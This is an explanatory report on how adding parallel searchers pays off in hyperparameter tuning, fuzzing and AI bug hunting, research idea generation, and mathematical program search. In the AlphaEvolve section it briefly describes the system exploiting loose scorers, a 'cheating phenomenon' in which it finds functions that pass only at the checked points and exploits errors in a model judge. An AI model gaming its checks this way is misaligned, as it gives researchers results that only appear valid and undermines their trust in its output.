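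Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

A commenter on LessWrong's page for *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the model had a fair chance to form a considered opinion, because the people had about ten minutes per proposal and the model wrote little and could not search the web. This objection has some support, since Fable 5 scored only 48% when it put less effort into reasoning.

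A judge who is right 60% or even 77% of the time would be a poor filter for mass-produced ideas. As a rough illustration, if one proposal in a thousand were excellent, a judge with 77% accuracy would accept most of the excellent ones but also 23% of the others, so only about one in 300 accepted proposals would be excellent. At 60% accuracy, it would be about one in 670.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a conference. Its labels come from reviewers' soundness scores for those papers. Like TASTE, it measures agreement with experts and can't show whether the experts are right about which research is worth doing.

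### Does ease of checking predict what AI will master?

Wei proposes a "verifier's law", according to which AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. The best tasks for training AI are those where everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, and many checks can run at once. The check should also closely track a solution's real quality and show which of several solutions is best. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly argues, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that a model can practise a verifiable task if it can start again after each attempt and make many attempts.

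As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would have trouble becoming popular. Existing benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, so we can't tell from them how much of AI's success is due to easy checking.

Some tasks are much harder to check than to attempt. In Wei's example, anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

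Alperen Keles, a blogger whose earlier post Wei recommends, objects that a machine can check only what somebody chose to write down, and that two people would write different tests for the same system. This makes some of Wei's examples seem harder to check. Wei says any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. A layperson can see whether photos load, but probably wouldn't notice that a stranger could read private messages.

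A task can also be infeasible even when checking is easy, because easy checks reduce the work per try but don't raise p, the chance that a try succeeds. A computer can test a guess at a 128-bit encryption key almost instantly, but a random guess is right only about once in 3 × 10^38 tries.

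## Why do hyperparameter sweeps split so well, and where does that stop?

Training sets a neural network's internal values, but somebody has to choose the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, before training starts. A sweep trains a model many times with different hyperparameters and keeps those that score best on data the model didn't train on.

Sweeps are the standard example of search-like work. The trials are independent, a program computes the score, and trials of similar models take about the same time. If a computer crashes, the researcher loses one trial and can run another in its place.

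### Random search

*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that picking hyperparameter combinations at random usually works better than the more obvious grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. A grid with four values for each of seven hyperparameters takes 16,384 trials. Random search usually does better because only a few hyperparameters matter much. Suppose a sweep has two hyperparameters and nine trials, and only the learning rate affects the score. A three-by-three grid tests three learning rates, three times each, while nine random trials test nine different ones.

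Bergstra and Bengio tuned small neural networks with seven hyperparameters on eight image data sets. Random searches of eight trials matched or beat grids that averaged 100 trials. Only one to four of the hyperparameters mattered on each data set. The learning rate was always one of them, but the others varied, so nobody could have known in advance which grid to use.

Sixty random trials have a 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95% chance of landing at least once in the best 5% of settings. This chance doesn't depend on the number of hyperparameters, and all 60 trials can run at once.

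However, the best 5% of settings may not be good enough. If only one setting in 10,000 works well, random search needs about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of finding one that does. The search range also matters. When Bergstra and Bengio added options for preprocessing the data, many of them harmful, random search needed 32 trials instead of 8 to beat the grid consistently. With 64 trials or more, it found better settings than the narrower search had.

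Random search was less reliable on deep belief networks, an older neural network design with 32 hyperparameters. On four of seven data sets, it did about as well as an expert who combined grid search with manual tuning, and on one it did better. The expert could use earlier results to choose the next trials.

### Stopping bad trials early

Many bad settings can be recognised long before training ends. Successive halving takes advantage of this by giving many settings a little training and the best ones more. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, illustrate it with nine settings, of which a third survive each stage. If a full training run takes nine hours, the schedule is:

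1. Train all nine settings for one hour.
2. Keep the best three and train them for two more hours.
3. Keep the best one and train it for six more hours.

This takes 21 machine-hours, compared with 81 for training all nine settings in full. With nine machines, the winner is ready after nine hours, the same time a single full run takes. However, a setting that starts slowly but would have finished best could be cut in the first hour.

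Early stopping also makes the trials depend on each other. Stage two can't begin until every trial in stage one has finished, so one slow trial holds up all the machines. Li and colleagues solve this with an asynchronous version called ASHA. Whenever a machine becomes free, the program looks for a setting that hasn't yet moved up and ranks in the best third of those that have finished its stage so far. If there is one, the machine continues training it; otherwise, the machine starts a new random setting.

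Suppose one of the original nine settings takes five hours over its first stage instead of one. Under ordinary successive halving, eight machines wait four hours for it, and the winner is ready after 13 hours. Under ASHA, the first four hours go like this, if the settings that have moved up stay in the best third:

| Hour | Settings that have finished stage one | Settings that move up | New settings started |
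|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 to stage two | 6 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 to stage two | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 2 to stage two | 4 |
| 4 | 22 | 1 to stage two, 1 to stage three | 4 |

No machine is ever idle, and the first fully trained model is ready after ten hours. However, some settings move up early and later turn out not to belong in the best third. Li and colleagues estimate that after n settings have finished the first stage, roughly the square root of n have moved up by mistake, so the share of mistakes shrinks as the sweep grows.

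In the ASHA experiments on image classifiers, 25 machines were only about ten times as fast as one on an easy task, where trying a few hundred settings was enough to find a good one. On a harder task, 25 machines cut the time from about 700 minutes to under 25, a speedup in line with the number of machines. With 500 machines tuning a language model, ASHA found good settings in about the time it takes to train one model, which is close to the minimum for any method that fully trains the model it selects.

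### What a single round wastes

When all trials run at once, none can benefit from another's result. Suppose the score has no noise and, as the learning rate increases, rises to a single peak and then falls. Nine evenly spaced trials narrow the peak's location to the interval between the best trial's two neighbors, which is 1/5 of the range. Nine more trials within that interval narrow it to 1/25, and a third round of nine narrows it to 1/125. That takes 27 trials in three rounds, whereas reaching the same precision in one round would take 249.

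Bayesian optimisation applies this idea to several hyperparameters at once. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict how well untried settings would score and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries a setting that looks either promising or informative, updates the model with the result, and picks again. In *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and colleagues (2011) found that such methods succeeded on the hardest deep belief network problems, where random search was unreliable. In *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*, Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion from a tuning competition.

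Bayesian methods don't always have an advantage over random search. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a set of 30 tuning tasks, shows no clear difference between random search and TPE, a widely used Bayesian method.

Bayesian optimisation can run several trials at once by filling in made-up scores for unfinished trials. But Li and colleagues point out that it then chooses new trials using a less accurate model than if it had waited for the real scores. With 500 machines and time for only one or two full training runs, it has little chance to update the model.

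### How many rounds are enough?

In some problems, a handful of rounds gives nearly all the benefit of adapting after every trial. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) studied this for clinical trials comparing two treatments. They measured regret, which is how much worse the patients do on average than if all of them had received the better treatment. Their method gives both treatments equally often in each batch and checks the results afterwards. Once one treatment is clearly ahead, every later patient gets it. If neither is clearly ahead before the last batch, everyone in that batch gets the one with the better average so far.

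The table shows how worst-case regret grows with the number of patients, T. The last column sets T to one million and omits constants and logarithmic factors, so its values are useful only for comparing rows.

| Batches | Regret grows as | With a million patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 1,250 |
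| One patient at a time | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

Going from one batch to two removes most of the regret, and the number of batches needed to match the last row grows only as log log T. The first batch must be small and the later ones much larger, because equal-sized batches do much worse.

In simulations with 10,000 to 40,000 patients and normally distributed outcomes, Perchet and colleagues' method did better with five batches than a standard algorithm did with about 50. In other cases, the standard algorithm usually had lower regret. But if each batch takes six months to produce results, the standard algorithm could need 28 years for a trial that their method finishes in a year and a half.

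In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) extended the result to any fixed number of treatments. They also found that achieving the best possible performance on easy comparisons, and not only in the worst case, requires more batches, about log T.

These results assume all the options are known at the start. When each result determines what is worth trying next, a few rounds may not be enough. The clearest proof comes from convex optimisation, which means finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each query gives the height and slope at one point. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly steps downhill. If the bowl can have sharp creases, halving the worst-case error takes about four times as many steps.

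Balkanski and Singer (2018) proved in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* that, for a function of d variables, an algorithm making many queries per round cannot guarantee substantially faster progress than one making a single query per round during roughly the first d^(1/3) rounds. This holds even if the number of queries per round grows as any fixed power of d, and even if the algorithm makes random choices. Arkadi Nemirovski had proved a similar result in 1994. In *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019) extended the limit to about √d rounds (1,000 rounds for a million variables) and gave a parallel method that beats gradient descent beyond that point.

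The proofs use functions built from a series of hidden directions, and the algorithm has to find each one before it can learn anything about the next. In a high-dimensional space, almost any guess is nearly perpendicular to a given hidden direction, so even a huge batch of guesses reveals only the next direction in the series. The algorithm needs another round to find the one after it.

The limit applies to the worst functions of this kind, and it disappears if the number of queries per round can grow exponentially with d, which is practical when d is small. For functions that are only approximately bowl-shaped, Liu (2026) similarly found in *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* that parallel queries reduce the number of rounds when there is only one variable but don't improve the standard rate in high dimensions.

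This may help explain why sweeps split so well. If only one to four hyperparameters matter, a large batch of trials can cover their range reasonably well. The network's weights may number in the billions, and training adjusts them through a long series of steps. The theorems don't prove that those steps have to be sequential, because training a neural network isn't a convex problem.

### Tuning a small model instead

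A full sweep is unaffordable when one training run costs millions of dollars. Developers can instead run the sweep on a small model and transfer the settings to the large one. The best learning rate usually changes with network size. A set of scaling rules called µP adjusts the learning rate and starting weights so that the same base settings stay close to the best as the network gets wider. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), the original µP work tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred the settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The tuning cost 7% as much as training the large model.

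Small models also train faster, which leaves time for more rounds as well as more trials. But their settings don't always transfer to deeper models or longer training. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), µP worked well for wider image models but poorly for a much deeper one. Longer training also calls for a lower learning rate. *Summer-22B* (2026), which describes a video model, corrects for this with a square-root rule, while *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses a cube-root rule. The two rules give learning rates that differ by a factor of about two when training is 100 times longer, so a developer can't assume that either is right for a new model.

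### Language models as tuners

Language models can also choose the trials. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine tuning methods on a small language model with 14 hyperparameters. Each method had 24 hours on one graphics processor, with five minutes per trial, and the researchers repeated every search three times. The score measures how well the trained model predicts text, and lower is better. The starting settings scored about 0.991.

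| Method | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Language model picks settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Language model edits the training code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Hybrid (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9739 | 17% |

The language model that could only pick settings stayed close to where it started and did worse than random search. The hybrid did best, using a classical algorithm but letting the language model override its suggestion in about 30% of trials. When a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, made 80% of the choices, the hybrid's score worsened to 0.9902.

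Each method ran its trials one after another, usually 300 or more, so the adaptive methods had hundreds of chances to learn from earlier results. With 300 processors and only five minutes, they would have had no earlier results to learn from.

Language models did better in later studies that used far fewer trials. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a language-model tuner reached a better score in 10 trials than TPE did in 30. In *Prior or Feedback?* (2026), a language model with 20 trials beat TPE with 25 in five of six comparisons. However, when *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) tested seven of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, on five optimisation tasks, models that did well on one task often did badly on another.

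A likely reason for the difference is that a language model already knows roughly which settings tend to work, which matters most when there are few results to learn from. This knowledge can also improve the choice of trials in the first round of a fully parallel sweep. But a language model may not be needed to supply it. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) attributes the language model's head start on tables of data to a good default configuration, and recommends starting a classical search from that default instead of paying for the model.

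## What do extra searchers find in bug hunting and idea generation?

People hunting for bugs in a program want to find all of them, whereas a hyperparameter sweep needs only one good setting. Finding the same bug again adds nothing, so the value of an extra searcher depends on how many new bugs they find.

### The discovery curve

Suppose each attempt has a fixed chance p_i of finding bug i. After n independent attempts, the expected number of different bugs found is

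S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

where the sum runs over all the bugs. A graph of S(n) is called a discovery curve. The formula is the one for coverage, with bugs in place of problems.

Suppose a program has 60 bugs. Each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of finding each of the ten most common bugs, a 1 in 100 chance for each of the next ten, and so on down to 1 in a million for each of the ten rarest.

| Attempts | Finds, including repeats | Different bugs found |
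|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 111 | 17.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,111 | 27.4 |
| 10,000 | 11,111 | 37.4 |
| 100,000 | 111,111 | 47.3 |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about ten bugs. By the thousandth attempt, searchers have found each of the most common bugs about 100 times, but probably none of the 20 rarest. If the program's owner fixes the 27 bugs found so far and pays for another thousand attempts, searchers will find only about three more.

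If one machine makes those first thousand attempts in a thousand hours, a thousand machines can find the same 27 bugs in an hour. But if all thousand machines run for a thousand hours, they find about 56 bugs, which is only twice as many for a thousand times the computing.

### Random inputs

Fuzzing finds bugs by automatically feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how it scales, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. They concluded that finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines, but a linear gain in new bugs takes exponentially more machines. Each additional bug found within 24 hours might require doubling the number of machines.

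In one illustration, Google has stopped finding new bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who then ran 250 million machines for a month would find at most five more.

Böhme and Falk simulated different numbers of machines instead of running the experiments on them. They recorded when each bug appeared in ordinary runs and divided those times by the number of simulated machines. The result about known bugs follows almost automatically from this division. The result about new bugs is more informative because it depends on how slowly new bugs appeared in the real runs. It also overstates the benefit of extra machines, since real machines lose some time coordinating.

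The exponential growth in search effort depends on having a few common bugs and many rare ones. It would not apply if all the bugs were equally easy to find or only one was left. Results also varied by program. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 simulated machines reached no more code than eight did, by one measure. On libxml2, a library for reading XML files, progress unexpectedly sped up partway through, so a period with few new discoveries doesn't prove that little is left to find.

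Fuzzing also benefits from sharing finds. The fuzzers in this study save any input that reaches new code and make small changes to it to produce more inputs. In a preliminary test, 32 such fuzzers with separate collections of saved inputs scaled little better than 32 that saved nothing. Sharing one collection helped greatly. Even in a search that looks like a series of independent tries, one find can be a starting point for the next.

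Several security researchers who responded to the results argued for building better fuzzers instead of running more of them. One pointed out that how hard a bug is to find depends on the fuzzer. A fuzzer that knows the grammar of valid inputs can reach more code with a fraction of the computing.

### A thousand runs on one operating system

AI models search for bugs by reading the code, guessing where it might fail and running it to check. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran many copies of its model on the same software. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If that means about 50, each cost less than $400 on average. The most serious bug had been in the code for 27 years. The run that found it cost less than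 $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost roughly $10,000. They found several important vulnerabilities (bugs an attacker could exploit), as well as a less serious one that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. FFmpeg is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, so fuzzers must trigger this bug very rarely, but a searcher that reads the code may find it much more often. Each kind of searcher has its own discovery curve, so a new kind can make discoveries quickly even when the old kind has almost stopped finding anything.

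A better model can also help more than extra runs. Anthropic ran three models once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each caused around 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest of five severity levels. Mythos Preview caused 595 at those levels and some more severe ones.

Outside Anthropic, it is harder to separate the effect of better searching from that of more searching. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 notable organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's programme for securing important software also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organisations may have searched much more. Epoch AI concluded that it was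 unclear how much the model helped find vulnerabilities in practice. Its clearer advantages were fewer false positives and better judgement of which vulnerabilities were serious.

### Crashes and reports

Bugs that corrupt a program's memory are easy to confirm because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects the error while the program runs. Carlini and colleagues say it perfectly separates real bugs from false reports. When they sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, all were real.

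A crash doesn't show how much a bug matters, though, and many bugs don't cause crashes, so somebody has to read each report and decide how serious the bug is. Anthropic hired security professionals to do this before sending reports to developers. They gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. But the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and when Anthropic published its account, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found.

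The curl project shows how this affects the people who receive the reports. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reports in *The pressure* and earlier posts that a flood of poor AI-written reports in 2025 cut the share that turned out to be real vulnerabilities from over 15% to below 5%. The maintainers therefore had to read more than 20 reports for each vulnerability, up from fewer than seven. At the end of January 2026, they stopped paying rewards for reports.

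By April, the junk reports had stopped. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of reports that were confirmed back at 15–16%, but reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. In May, the project got more than one a day, and Stenberg spent almost all his time on them. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. In late October, they moved the less serious reports to a public page, where outsiders could help assess them.

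curl also shows what happens when a new searcher arrives after many others. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, estimates that earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. In May, a scan with Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team agreed with one, of low severity. The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs. Stenberg thought the low count was natural, because the first tools had many more easy bugs to find.

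curl had more vulnerabilities left than the low count suggested. Stenberg later reported that the maintainers had confirmed 81 in 2026 by November. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 fixes in one October release, including one for the first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, which an Anthropic scanner had found. The 81 finds don't form a single discovery curve, because some of the vulnerabilities may have been in new code, and both the models and the number of people using them changed during the year.

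In November, the same scanner sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a way to reproduce the problem. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

Reproducing a problem confirmed that the program did something odd, but the maintainers still had to decide whether it could hurt anyone. Stenberg complains that many recent reports involve combinations of options that nobody is likely to use.

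### Finding the same things

Searchers with similar tools often find the same bugs. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Most were correct, but duplicate reports from different people now arrived every day, which had never happened before. In May 2026, TechRadar's *Almost entirely unmanageable* quoted Linus Torvalds, the kernel's lead maintainer, on the "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools.

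Duplicates waste the maintainers' time, but maintainers can also use them to estimate how many bugs remain. Suppose one searcher finds 40 bugs and another finds 50, with 20 in common. The second searcher found half of the first one's bugs. If that searcher also found half of all the bugs, there are about 100 in total, and 30 are still undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. With bugs, the estimate is usually too low, because both searchers tend to find the same easy bugs, and using similar tools increases the overlap.

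### Four thousand research ideas

Research ideas repeat too. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. After they removed ideas too similar to earlier ones, only about 200 per topic were left. The share of new ideas fell with each batch, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off. The researchers measured similarity between ideas with a small language model, and the exact number left depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as duplicates.

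Most of the remaining ideas were not worth pursuing, so an AI ranker picked the best ones. Expert reviewers then scored these and ideas by human researchers, without knowing who had written which. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. In a separate condition, one of the authors picked the best 49 AI ideas by hand, and only 17 of them were also among the ranker's choices.

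The AI ideas' lead disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

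One possible explanation is that the ranker and the first reviewers both rated proposals highly when they sounded novel. Choosing a few ideas from thousands would then favour the ones that sounded best, whether or not they worked. The human researchers had each submitted only one idea, so their ideas had not been selected in this way.

These results come from an older model, and a newer one may produce a wider range of ideas. But using several models may add less variety than expected. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave open-ended requests to many language models and found that different developers' models often gave very similar answers. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most answers described time as a river or a weaver. These were everyday requests, so research ideas could overlap more or less than these answers did.

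### The best of a thousand

A laboratory that can pursue only one idea cares about the best idea, not the number of different ones. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best one grows slowly with the number of ideas. The table gives this expected quality in standard deviations above the average idea. The last column gives it for the idea chosen by a judge who picks the better of two random ideas only 60% of the time.

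| Ideas | Best idea | Idea chosen by the unreliable judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

With a thousand ideas, the unreliable judge does about as well as a perfect judge with four. The calculation assumes that the judge's score is the idea's true quality plus normally distributed noise, which multiplies every number in the middle column by 0.31. The best AI model in the TASTE test also had a 60% success rate, although the pairs of proposals there were supposed to be fairly clear-cut.

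This means duplicates do less harm than they might seem to. The best of 200 different ideas is about 2.7 standard deviations above average, and the best of 4,000 would be about 3.6. A better judge or a more varied source of ideas could easily make more difference than that. The best of ten ideas from a source with the same average quality but twice the spread is nearly as good as the best of a thousand from an ordinary source.

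However, the value of research ideas may not follow a normal distribution. If a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest, extra ideas are worth more than they would be under a normal distribution. For example, suppose that each time the value doubles, only a quarter as many ideas reach it. The best idea then becomes about ten times as valuable with every hundredfold increase in the number of ideas, though a laboratory would still need to recognise it.

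### Keeping searchers apart

The simplest way to reduce duplicates is to start each searcher in a different place. Carlini and colleagues told each agent to focus on a different file, so that hundreds of agents wouldn't all find the same bug. They had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then started with the highest-rated files. This order matters when the budget won't cover every file, but it also means later runs will probably find less.

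Suppose a program has 100 equally promising files. If 100 agents each pick a file at random, they will cover about 63, and it takes about 460 agents to cover 99. If each agent is assigned a different file, 100 agents cover all 100. Assignment saves even more agents if they would otherwise crowd into the same few files. It doesn't reduce repetition when several agents search the same file, and an agent that concentrates on one file may miss a bug that involves several.

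Another approach is to let searchers see what others have found. The fuzzers with a shared collection did so well because of this, and people now do something similar. Stenberg reports that when curl announces a set of vulnerabilities and their fixes, researchers immediately use AI models to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. These searches can't begin until the earlier finds are public, so they form a new round.

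Listing earlier ideas may not be enough to stop a model from repeating them. Si, Yang and Hashimoto included the titles of previous ideas in the prompt and told the model to avoid them, but it still repeated itself. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch had more success in *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), when they asked GPT-4 for new products for college students. Their best prompt had the model list short ideas, revise the list to make the ideas bolder and more different from each other, and then describe each one. The results were almost as varied as those from groups of people. The steps must be done in order, but many copies of the model could follow them at once, each with a different part of the topic.

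Dividing a topic is harder than dividing a program, because nobody has a list of all the places a good research idea might be. A laboratory could assign each agent a different paper, method or unexplained result to start from, but the agents might never find an idea that fits none of these starting points.

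## Which mathematical problems yield to mass sampling and program search?

Some mathematical problems ask for an object, such as an arrangement of points or a set of numbers. They are easier to search than a research topic because they have a fixed set of candidates and a program that can check any of them. Other problems ask for a proof that a statement holds in every case, which no number of examples can provide.

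One theorem about Pythagorean triples involves both finding an example and ruling out every possibility. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The first part needs only one successful division, which a computer can check in a second. To prove the second part, they had to rule out all of the more than 10^2355 ways to divide 7,825 numbers, and the proof takes up almost 200 terabytes.

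One counterexample disproves a general statement, so searching for an object can also produce a disproof. But a program can only check counterexamples that have a finite description, and it can't check some of those. If the counterexample is an infinite object, somebody usually has to prove that it has the right properties.

Searching for an object is also easier than searching for a proof because, unlike half a proof, a partly successful candidate can be scored. If the record is an arrangement of 500 points, one with 490 is nearly as good and might be worth improving.

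### How program search works

Google DeepMind (2023) introduced a system called FunSearch that uses a language model to write programs, which in turn build mathematical objects. Its best-known result is on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points with no three in a line. The points lie on a grid that has three positions in each dimension and wraps around at the edges, so in eight dimensions there are 3^8 = 6,561 points to choose from. The search goes like this:

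1. A person writes a scorer and most of a program, leaving out one function. That function gives each point a priority, and the rest of the program adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would break the rules.
2. The language model reads two of the better functions found so far and writes a new one.
3. The scorer runs the program with the new function and counts the points in the resulting set.
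4. Working functions go into a store, from which FunSearch picks examples for later prompts.

FunSearch divides its store of functions into separate "islands". From time to time, it clears the islands with the lowest scores and restarts them with functions from the better ones. The islands work much like the subherds in Wright's account of livestock breeding.

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the paper on FunSearch, reports 140 separate runs on the eight-dimensional problem, of which four reached the record size of 512 points. At that rate, a single run would have a 97% chance of missing the record, and it would take about 103 runs to have a 95% chance of reaching it. The runs are independent, so they could all happen at once.

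Within a FunSearch run, new programs build on earlier ones. The researchers tested how much this matters by having it search for "admissible sets", which mathematicians use to build large cap sets in many dimensions. FunSearch found a set of the full size in two of five runs. When the model wrote every program from the same initial prompt, with no earlier programs to improve on, it failed in all five. These counts are weak evidence, because a method that works 40% of the time would also fail five times in a row about 8% of the time. But the average scores also led the researchers to conclude that building new prompts from earlier programs was critical.

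Finding that set took about two million programs. When the researchers replaced the language model with random changes to the code, even 50 million programs didn't come close.

After FunSearch found a smaller admissible set, the researchers studied it and noticed a symmetry. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets, and only this version found the largest set they tested. Although more runs of the original search could have started at any time, the restricted search could not start until someone had noticed the symmetry.

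### AlphaEvolve and 67 problems

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can rewrite whole files of code instead of a single short function, and it needs thousands of samples from a language model where FunSearch needed millions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it on several.

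AlphaEvolve usually writes programs that search for a mathematical object. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow, compute-heavy call to the language model can therefore start a search that goes through millions of candidates using little compute. Broad search programs may make the early gains, and specialised ones the last small improvements.

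The method suits problems with a smooth score, where a small improvement to the object slightly raises the score. On one problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they touched each other. Georgiev and colleagues did better with a score based on the distances between cylinders, because counting the pairs that touched would have given no credit for a near miss.

AlphaEvolve can often improve only the upper or the lower limit on an unknown constant. One of the 67 problems concerns the largest constant C for which a certain inequality holds for every non-negative function. Mathematicians had shown that C lies between 1.28 and about 1.51. One well-chosen function is enough to prove that C is smaller than 1.51, and AlphaEvolve found functions that lowered this upper limit. Raising the lower limit would require a proof about all functions, which this kind of search can't provide.

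Some of the improvements were small. Georgiev and colleagues studied Kakeya sets in finite grids. Such a set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found new constructions in three, four and five dimensions, but they improved only the smaller terms in the formula for the set's size. The two largest terms were the same as in the best earlier construction.

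These constructions were supposed to work for infinitely many grid sizes, but a scorer can test only some of those sizes, so another AI system, Deep Think, wrote proofs. In three dimensions, a third system translated a proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for that system, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

AlphaEvolve sometimes needed a hint. For one problem about Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, it initially found only constructions much worse than the known ones. When the researchers ran it again and gave it the achievable size, but not the method, it immediately found much better constructions and eventually matched the known size. It generally did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

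AlphaEvolve also exploited loose scorers, a behavior Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". This happened, for example, when a scorer checked a condition at separate points instead of across the whole function. If a function must never be negative and the scorer checks only a thousand points, the search may find a function that dips below zero between them. Some scorers relied on a cheap language model's judgment, and the search exploited its mistakes too. Each new program builds on the highest-scoring ones so far, so once one has found a loophole, later ones are likely to use it.

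On the inequality problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared runs with 2 to 20 parallel threads that shared their best constructions. Runs with 20 threads beat the previous record much sooner than runs with 2, but used more calls to the language model in total.

A cheaper model needed about twice as many calls to get the same result on this problem, but it still cost less overall because its price per token (the unit of text used for billing) was at least 15 times lower. Many runs with the cheapest model beat the record for a few dollars. However, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions for the Nikodym problem.

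### A million cases at once

A program search can find an example but can't prove that none exists. Heule and colleagues used cube-and-conquer, which splits a problem into cases, to prove that the numbers up to 7,825 have no suitable division.

They first wrote the problem as a logical formula, with a true-or-false variable for the group each number belongs to. A program then split the problem into cases by choosing a number, considering both groups for it, and repeating this with other numbers. It looked ahead to find the choices that would simplify the formula most. For instance, if 3 and 4 are in the same group, 5 has to go in the other one.

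This produced a million cases, or "cubes", each with some of the numbers already in place. A second program, a SAT solver, showed that no case led to a valid division. The cases together cover every possibility, so this proves the theorem. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, or a little over two minutes of processor time per case.

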